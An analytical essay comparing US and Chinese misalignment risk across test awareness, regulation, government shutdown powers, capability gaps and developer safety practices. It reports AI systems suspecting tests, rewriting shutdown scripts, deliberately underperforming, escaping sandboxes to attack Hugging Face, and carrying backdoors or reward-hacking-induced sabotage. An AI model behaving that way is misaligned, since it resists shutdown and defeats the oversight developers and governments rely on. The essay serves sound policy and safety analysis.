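Leading models often suspect they are being tested, which makes all of these results harder to trust. According to Help Net Security, Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic said this made the model's real behaviour harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version considered whether it was in an alignment test in 96% of cases. Concordia also saw frequent signs of this suspicion when it tested whether DeepSeek V4 Pro would resist shutdown.

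Suppose model A recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. If it misbehaves in 3% of all tests, it misbehaves in 30% of the tests it does not recognise. Model B never recognises a test and misbehaves in 10% of them. Model A has the better score, but if it could tell when work was real, it would misbehave three times as often as model B in real use. More capable models are probably better at spotting tests, so this error could favour the most advanced American models in comparisons with Chinese ones.

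Suspicion can also make a model behave worse, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation may break rules if it expects no harm. Anthropic's models had been told that they were in a simulation when they entered other organisations' real systems. DeepSeek V4 Pro might have rewritten some of its shutdown scripts because it took the exercise for a puzzle. Nobody can correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount without knowing which effect is stronger in each model.

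Records of what models do in ordinary work would help, but only the developer has most of them. In Chinese models with open weights, outsiders can look for the internal activity that accompanies suspicion of a test, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves differently. For closed American models, they need the developer to run that experiment or give them access.

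## Whether either government would stop a dangerous project

If a developer's promises and tests fail, its government could still stop a dangerous project before anyone loses control of the AI. To do this, officials would have to learn of the danger in time, have the power to halt the project, and be willing to use that power.

A government will stop a dangerous project only if it learns of the danger in time, is able to halt the project, and chooses to, so a serious weakness in any one of these limits how much the others help. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chances of these are 20%, 90% and 50% respectively. The government then stops 9% of dangerous projects (20% × 90% × 50%), and a developer's 30% risk of producing misaligned AI falls only to about 27%. If the government could always halt the project, the 9% would rise to 10%, while doubling its chance of learning in time would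 raise it to 18%. The Chinese state's power over companies therefore adds little safety if its officials can't recognise a dangerous model.

### China's approval process

A company that wants to offer a chatbot or similar service to the public in China must first assess its security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes this registration as the main way generative AI services get clearance. American developers need no such approval, so China has the stronger check on paper.

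In practice the check mostly covers a model's outputs. TC260, a standards committee that the CAC supervises, set out the tests in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), which lists 31 risks in five groups, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". The company asks the model at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permissible ones.

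A misaligned model could easily pass such a test of its answers. The process also starts late, because the CAC's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. A Chinese developer could therefore have an accident like OpenAI's sandbox escape before it had to register anything.

Newer Chinese tests may not fill this gap. In July, a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark for AI models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will also cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the 2024 requirements, which suggests that the centre is extending existing checks rather than testing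 whether a model would try to escape.

In May, the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents that come closer to addressing the risk of misaligned AI. According to The Straits Times, the guidelines require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and they list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. They also state that users should keep the final say over agents' decisions.

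### The AI Safety Governance Framework

China's most explicit official document on misaligned AI is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260 drafted it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance and published it on 14 September, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The 2024 and 2025 versions had already described a future AI that might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern about loss of control in the 2025 version.

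In the preface to the new version, TC260 writes that AI is already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, in which models help improve themselves and so speed up their own progress. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this progress will exceed what people can foresee and control. One of the framework's five principles is to prevent loss of control. TC260 wants laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses to keep AI under human control. It also names agents that behave uncontrollably as a prominent risk.

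A separate box describes three kinds of incident, based on industry reports:

- Models rewrote or disabled shutdown scripts so that they could go on working.
- Models that noticed a test deliberately did worse or concealed what they had done.
- Models broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to improve their test scores.

TC260 names no companies, but the last item closely matches the attack on Hugging Face. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes an AI harder to control or interrupt and makes safety test results harder to trust. The officials and experts who wrote this understand misalignment well, regardless of what Chinese regulators currently check for.

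The framework also makes promoting innovation the first priority and lists other countries' export controls among the risks to AI security. It is not binding, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use it as a standard for judging companies. A company that needs the CAC's approval for its next product therefore has good reason to follow the CAC's guidance.

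China still has no general AI law. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, said in August that the country was speeding up research into one. On 3 November the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said China would accelerate AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). If "whole life cycle" includes training and internal use, those standards could cover the period before a company has to register its model.

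### American state laws and the June order

In the United States, states have done most of the lawmaking. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

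SB 53 covers misalignment more directly than China's approval process does. Each company it covers must explain in its framework how it deals with the risk that a model it uses internally will get around the company's oversight, and must regularly send the state a summary of its risk assessments for internal use. But the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, so a company could argue that it does not have to report a similar attack.

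New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). METR could review Anthropic's safety case only because Anthropic agreed, whereas a legal requirement would extend outside review to developers that would rather avoid it.

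None of these laws requires a licence to train or release a model. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer the law covers. President Trump has also tried to limit state regulation, signing an order in December 2025 on overriding state AI laws (Lathrop GPM, *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*, 2026).

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026). Under the order, national security agencies work with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, on a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. A sufficiently capable model becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer may give the government early access. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive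 Order* (2026) explains that this access can last up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some in industry wanted 14.

Participation is voluntary. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order expressly rules out using it to create a licensing or approval requirement. The benchmark is still relevant to loss of control, but it measures only a model's abilities, so a model with ordinary abilities and a dangerous tendency would not trigger a review.

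The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). That may deter criminals, but it does little about an AI that attacks a system without being told to.

| Rule | Binding on developers | Main requirement | Approval needed before release |
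|---|---|---|---|
| CAC registration | Yes | Security assessment, mostly of content | Yes, for public services |
| Framework 3.0 | No | Advice on managing risks, including loss of control | No |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Published framework, incident reports within 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | No |
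| Order of June 2026 | No | Up to 30 days of early government access | No |

### Power to halt a project

Ten days after signing an order that ruled out licensing, the Trump administration forced Anthropic's most advanced models off the market. According to Anthropic's statement, quoted in Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a government letter on 12 June told the company to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

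The government used its power to control exports. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, but it understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that Anthropic considered the problem narrow. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* instead attributes the government's pressure to a hacking incident linked to China. In both accounts, officials were worried about what people might do with the models.

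So Washington has more power than its voluntary rules suggest. It can make a leading model unavailable within hours, without a new law or a public explanation. Using export controls to stop a training run would be harder to justify, because they concern foreigners' access to technology. An order barring foreign staff would disrupt a laboratory that relied on them, but the company might continue with its American employees or challenge the order in court. The interruption was also temporary, and in November Anthropic put a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, on general release.

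Chinese officials could go further. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining the people responsible. A Chinese company would struggle to resist. DeepSeek, for instance, is now partly state-owned, according to the Asia Society's report on July's conference in Shanghai.

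But the computers running a dangerous Chinese project may be in another country. According to the same report, Chinese companies still train their frontier models largely on advanced Nvidia chips that they access through partners abroad. Chinese police cannot enter a data centre in Malaysia, but they could order the company's engineers in Beijing to end the training run remotely, which would work as long as the engineers still controlled it. If the AI had copied itself onto other computers, China would need help from foreign governments, as the United States would in the same position. The Chinese government has more power over its companies than the US government has over American ones, but that advantage is largest before an AI escapes.

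### Whether officials would notice the danger

CAISI has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it test their models. But it has no power to demand access to a model or block a release. The Asia Society's study of the two bureaucracies calls this an "expertise-authority gap", because the agencies with the strongest legal powers know much less about evaluating models.

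Politics has also disrupted CAISI's work. In April the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations while agencies carried out the executive order. CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models in July, so the pause was either short or incomplete. Since April 2024, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and national laboratories have also tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon.

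China has capable evaluators but has not put any of them in charge. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country in international discussions, is a network of institutions rather than an agency. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origins and the obstacles it faces at home. According to AI Frontiers, the network lets Beijing avoid choosing a winner among competing institutions.

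Shanghai AI Lab is perhaps the most technically skilled member. There is little public evidence that it can demand access to an unreleased model from DeepSeek or Alibaba, or that its findings affect whether a company gets approval. It also develops its own models, so other developers might be reluctant to show it theirs.

Chinese officials acknowledge some of these weaknesses. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre under the CAC, said in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards. Another expert on the programme said companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would do spot checks. Spot checks for loss of control will be useful only if inspectors know what to look for.

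A warning that did reach the CAC might get to China's top leaders quickly. Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, can see the regulator's work directly through a Party commission. But the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. Officials whose main job is controlling information may be quicker to report a chatbot that insults a leader than one that has tampered with its own logs.

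American officials therefore have a modest advantage in knowledge, mostly about weapons and cyberattacks and less about misalignment. METR read Anthropic's internal risk report and still wasn't confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. A government with less access than METR is unlikely to discover by itself that an unreleased model is misaligned, so officials in both countries would probably depend on the developer to tell them.

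### Whether leaders would choose to stop

On 12 September Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk said they agreed. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). TC260 published its framework, which warns about self-improving AI, on the same day, so Beijing was rejecting an American proposal to slow down while its own experts took the danger seriously.

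Trump rejected the proposal as well. He compared AI's critics to "very negative forces" and said he wanted to keep the American lead over China (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). He also called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. Before meeting Xi later that month, he wrote that AI would be a big topic, but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and that China felt the same.

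The two governments have different reasons for resisting a slowdown. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) that Americans mostly debate safety against speed, while the Chinese debate control against speed. Its main example is an essay by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, which lists six kinds of risk from AI. Chen began with political security and warned that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could cause unrest. He wanted stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and more Chinese technology, and did not propose slowing development.

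China's government also wants adoption of AI agents and the latest smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The more offices and factories rely on agents, the more disruptive it would be to switch off a faulty model everywhere, although an order to stop training the next model would be much less disruptive.

Xi's own statements are ambiguous. His July speech in Shanghai contained his first known reference to "loss of control" specifically about AI, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. DigiChina, a Stanford project, is not sure he meant misalignment, but sees a possible clue in his distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks. TC260's framework uses the same terms, and lists models that deceive their evaluators among the inherent risks and AI that escapes human control among the secondary ones. Xi may have had these dangers in mind, or his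 speechwriters may have borrowed the standard vocabulary.

In November, Qiushi, the Party's main theoretical journal, published a stronger statement. The essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

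The essay makes it easier for a Chinese official to raise the subject, since nobody can now dismiss it as a purely foreign worry, but it does not commit anyone to act. After July's conference, Alvin Wang Graylin wrote for the Asia Society that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to get far with regulators focused on information security. The essay came later, so the Party's priorities may be changing. New tests in the CAC's approval process would be better evidence of that than another essay.

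A government that refuses to slow the whole AI industry may still stop one dangerous model. The suspension of Fable 5 shows that an administration hostile to regulation will block a product if it sees an immediate threat to national security. Chinese leaders would probably act at least as fast against an AI that threatened Party rule. Both governments would find it harder to act on an ambiguous warning from a few researchers about their country's best model while the other country was close behind. Nothing either has done suggests that it would accept a long delay on such evidence. The American attitude could change sooner than the Chinese one, because voters can replace a president and Amodei is already asking Congress for a law that would let the government block risky training.

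### The dialogue and the incident channel

Each government would find it easier to stop a project if it trusted the other to do the same. Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced two modest steps toward that trust, though neither government agreed to slow AI development. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, due to meet next by November, and a channel for communicating about "SI incidents".

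The two governments' accounts of the agreement use different terms. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The difference would matter if it affected what the two sides report. For example, a break-in at a foreign company by a fairly ordinary AI agent would be an AI incident, but few people would call the agent superintelligent.

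The channel could be valuable after an escape. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese bank, much as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government. A quick message from Washington could explain what had happened and help the bank shut the agents out. But Washington can pass on only what the company has told it, and may hesitate to reveal how capable the company's newest model is.

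Some people at the Shanghai conference suggested modeling such cooperation on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to keep encounters between their navies from turning into fights. Neither side had to trust the other for it to work. An AI version could begin with a common list of incident types, a standard reporting form and an agreed severity threshold.

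In the previous attempt at a dialogue, American diplomats and White House staff met Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended when the American administration changed. The Asia Society attributes the channel's end mainly to its reliance on generalists who lacked the expertise and authority to deal with frontier models.

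The new dialogue could have the same problem. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was due to lead for the United States, although the Treasury has little experience with AI. China's foreign ministry cannot give orders to the CAC or the security services.

If the two governments agreed to halt a dangerous kind of project, each would need a way to check that the other had stopped. Chinese researchers have argued that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the model itself. US officials may see requests for such access as an attempt to obtain American technology, and CAISI can look like an arm of the security services to Chinese officials because it works closely with American companies. The two sides could start by testing models whose weights are already public, since this would not give either side access to new technology.

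## Whether today's practices predict those of a winner

pR is the chance of misaligned AI if a Chinese developer wins, but all the evidence about Chinese developers' safety practices comes from companies that are behind. A winner would have overtaken OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it might have changed a great deal along the way or been unusual to begin with.

The race could favour careless developers. Suppose a Chinese developer is equally likely to become careful, with a 0.2 risk of producing misaligned AI, or hasty, with a 0.5 risk. Its average risk is 0.35. If haste doubles its chance of overtaking the Americans, it will have been hasty in two-thirds of the cases where it wins, and pR is 0.4. The winner's skill could instead lower pR, because a company that overtakes the best laboratories in the world must have excellent engineers, who may also be good at finding and correcting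 misalignment.

### How far ahead American developers are

Analysts often estimate the American lead by comparing open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, with closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, identified when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

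The research group Epoch AI finds a slightly longer average gap on its index of general ability. Most gaps in hacking ability are even longer.

| Measure | Chinese or open-weight side | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General ability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | Best open-weight models | 4 months |
| Hacking, July 2026 (UK AI Security Institute) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
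| Hacking, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Largest data centres, November 2026 (Epoch AI) | Huawei's Horinger site | 7% of the American site's capacity |

Estimates of the gap also depend on the test. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even by accident, so the longer estimate may be closer to the truth.

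A three-month gap suggests that an existing Chinese company could win simply by continuing to catch up, especially if American developers paused. Anthropic's six-week delay is nearly half that long. However, Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real lead could be longer. The gap would also be harder to close if AI sped up research. At twice today's pace, a developer three months behind would have to make up as much progress as now takes six months.

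The UK institute's estimate, from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, was lower than its estimate of six to ten months for most of 2025. The later figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which used different tests, so comparing the two does not show that the gap has widened again. A lag in hacking makes it harder for China to use its own AI to steal an American model, though human spies could still do it. The lag also means that Chinese developers have had less practice containing models that can break out of a sandbox.

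Comparing data centres suggests that China is unlikely, for now, to win through scale alone. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the power available to Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, and then the number of chips inside. It puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, still far below Colossus 2's capacity today.

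The United States has received about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Scott Alexander's rule of thumb was that ten times the computing power gives a lead of one to two years. By that rule, the United States' sevenfold advantage should give it a lead of roughly 10 to 20 months, which is much longer than most measured gaps.

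Chinese companies have therefore been making up the difference in other ways. Parekh names three: using smuggled Nvidia chips, renting Nvidia chips abroad, and training their own models on the outputs of American ones. Washington and the American laboratories moved against all three in November 2026, and Parekh pictures the American lead growing as a result, from between three and six months to nine months. Domestic chips will not soon replace what China loses. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia and think it unlikely to catch up by 2030.

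To win despite all this, China will probably need a large gain in efficiency, a long American pause, or a stolen model. Each route would produce a different kind of winner, and pR is the average risk across the routes, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose China has a 6% chance of winning by catching up, with a 0.3 risk of misalignment, and a 4% chance of winning by theft, with a 0.5 risk. Then pR is 0.38. If better security at American laboratories halved the chance of China winning by theft, pR would fall to 0.35, even though no Chinese developer had become more careful.

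### Whether safeguards come with capability

Chinese developers may neglect some precautions because their models do not yet need them. If so, they would probably adopt each safeguard at about the same capability level as American developers did. The evidence from cases with known dates is mixed.

DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. Raschka puts it 130 days behind the closed frontier, counting from OpenAI's release of o1-preview in September 2024. OpenAI published safety results for o1-preview on the day of its release. DeepSeek published safety results for R1 in the journal *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after release, though Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) reports that DeepSeek was the first major AI company to put such research through peer review.

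DeepSeek was slower than OpenAI and Anthropic to take precautions against loss of control. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, METR (then called ARC Evals) tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. Anthropic published its first safety policy that September, when GPT-4 was still the strongest public model. DeepSeek had a model roughly as capable as GPT-4 by December 2024, but its own risk policy came only in late 2026, as did Concordia AI's test of whether a DeepSeek model could escape control.

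| Safeguard | American case | Chinese case | Delay after reaching similar capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety results | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, September 2025 | About 8 months |
| Published outside test of self-copying | GPT-4, March 2023 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, November 2026 | About 2 years |
| Written policy on dangerous capabilities | Anthropic, September 2023 | DeepSeek, December 2026 | About 2 years |
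| Restricted release because of hacking ability | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Little or none |

The last case is the most encouraging. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. When Z.ai reached a similar level about four months later, it delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights and publicly cited safety. A researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory doing so. Z.ai also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai's previous model had refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight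 AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

But the restriction was brief, and the safeguards were weak. By 17 September, about a month after GLM-5.3's launch, CAISI was describing it as an open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor that wants tighter limits on Chinese AI, but Epoch AI also found the model capable of building working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

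Four cases are too few to tell whether capability or the passage of time is responsible. Time could matter because, by 2026, Chinese developers had years of American practice to copy and news of escaped agents to worry them. Either explanation suggests that a winning Chinese developer would take more precautions than today's companies do. But in all four cases, a follower copied something a leader had already done. A Chinese developer in the lead would face dangers that nobody had handled before, so it would have no American example to copy.

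If Chinese models trail by six or seven months in hacking, a Chinese developer could have a model in early 2027 that is capable of escaping as OpenAI's did in July 2026. It might take somewhat longer, because OpenAI's model was unreleased. If the developer then paused its own training, as OpenAI did, that would be better evidence about pR than any policy document.

### If the state takes over

The Chinese government might not leave the decisive system to a private company. In October 2026, two ministries proposed export controls covering 23 AI technologies. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), the draft would prohibit generating malicious code and restrict the discovery of vulnerabilities. Concordia AI judged that the controls would not end open-weight releases. The proposal still shows that the state becomes more involved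 as models become more powerful.

A state project would inherit the companies' engineers and probably their technical habits, but it might not keep their promises. For example, ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's policy requires the teams that evaluate a model's safety to be organisationally independent of the teams that release it. A ministry could drop that rule, and if the project never released its model, there would be no release decision for the rule to apply to. The policy also relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, so its strictness would depend on which experts the state appointed.

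A state that saw its best model as a strategic asset would also keep the weights secret, so outsiders could have less evidence about pR just as a Chinese victory became more likely. The US government might take over American projects too, in which case Anthropic's and OpenAI's current practices would become a poorer guide to pH.

### Stolen and copied models

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the effects of its alignment training along with its abilities, because the weights encode both. The thief does not get the developer's filters, monitoring systems, or staff who know the model's faults. A stolen model that worked exactly as Anthropic intended might refuse to serve Beijing. The thief would then consider it misaligned and want to retrain it.

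Retraining can easily undo safety training. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that retraining OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, stripped its safeguards. Even harmless training data weakened them somewhat. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, and the model began giving misaligned answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. A government that retrained a stolen model for hacking could unintentionally change the model's character.

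Bad tendencies can also survive retraining. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when given a particular trigger, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. If an American model had a hidden fault, a stolen copy would probably have it too, and the thief would know less than the developer about where to look.

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, copies much less. The new model learns from whatever outputs the developer collects. A company trying to catch up would mostly collect solutions to programming and mathematics problems, which contain few examples of a model admitting failure or accepting correction. It could collect such examples too, but it usually copies to gain ability.

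Traits can also pass from one model to another through data that doesn't mention them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers acquired the trait. Misalignment could spread in the same way. But the effect appeared only when both models started from the same or a very similar base model. Chinese developers generally train their own base models, so their models would probably not pick up Claude's or GPT's hidden traits, good or bad, this way. No public experiment appears to have tested whether a frontier model's alignment survives distillation into another company's model.

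A Chinese developer is unlikely to win through theft or distillation alone. Stealing a model would bring it level with the leader on the day of the theft, and training on a leader's outputs is a poor way to surpass that leader. To win, the developer would have to do further training on its own, and it would then need its own ways of preventing misalignment.

### Practices that make models behave better

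Some of those methods are public, including one that Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025. They taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini a written rule against covert actions, such as lying to a user or secretly breaking a restriction, and trained them to reason about the rule before acting. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Part of the improvement may be illusory, because the trained models were more likely to recognise a test, and recognising it made them behave better.

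In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks during training. It went on to do worse things, including trying to sabotage safety research code in 12% of trials. Training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting helped more. The model still cheated, but the broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%, apparently because it no longer associated cheating with being bad.

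Chinese developers can adopt published methods like these, which narrows the gap between pH and pR most when a method requires few resources and is easy to describe. Publication narrows the gap less when success depends on private data, long experience or a large monitoring system. American companies might also stop publishing if the race became closer.

There is much less evidence about the practices that outsiders can compare most easily. No study has shown that a company with a safety framework, a whistleblowing policy or a long risk report produces less misaligned models than it would have without them. Such an effect would be hard to isolate because companies adopt many practices at once. One rough check is to see whether companies with better grades in the Future of Life Institute's Index have more honest models. Anthropic's Claude Opus models fit that pattern, but other companies'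 models don't. Google DeepMind came third in the Index, and its Gemini models were among the most deceptive. DeepSeek came second from last, but one of its models was among the more honest.

These practices might still lower the risk without changing how a model behaves. Monitoring could catch a misaligned model before it did harm, and a framework could lead managers to delay training. But METR attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to their limited capabilities, and a much stronger system would not have those limits. It might also detect and evade tests and monitoring that work today.

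### What a gap in practices is worth

An invented example shows how much depends on this uncertainty. In it, a decisive AI system has a 0.5 chance of being misaligned if its developer takes no precautions. An American developer takes every precaution now known, and a Chinese developer takes a fifth of them. For simplicity, each precaution reduces the chance of misalignment by the same amount, so the Chinese developer gets a fifth of the American developer's reduction.

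| | All precautions together halve the risk | All precautions together cut the risk by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| American developer, all precautions (pH) | 0.25 | 0.475 |
| Chinese developer, a fifth of them (pR) | 0.45 | 0.495 |
| Chinese developer, three-fifths of them (pR) | 0.35 | 0.485 |

The Chinese developer looks equally careless in both columns. Adopting all of the precautions would lower pR by 0.2, from 0.45 to 0.25, if they work well, but by only 0.02 if they hardly work on a system that strong.

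If an aligned American future is worth 100 points, an aligned Chinese one 70 and misaligned AI 0, the gap in practices adds 14 points to the advantage of an American victory in the first case and 1.4 in the second. The difference in values adds 22.5 points in the first case and 15.75 in the second. If the Chinese developer had raised its share of the precautions to three-fifths by the time it won, the gap in practices would add half as much, 7 points in the first case and 0.7 in the second.

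The most important precautions may also be ones nobody has invented yet. If so, the share of today's precautions a company takes would mainly be evidence of how hard it would look for new ones.
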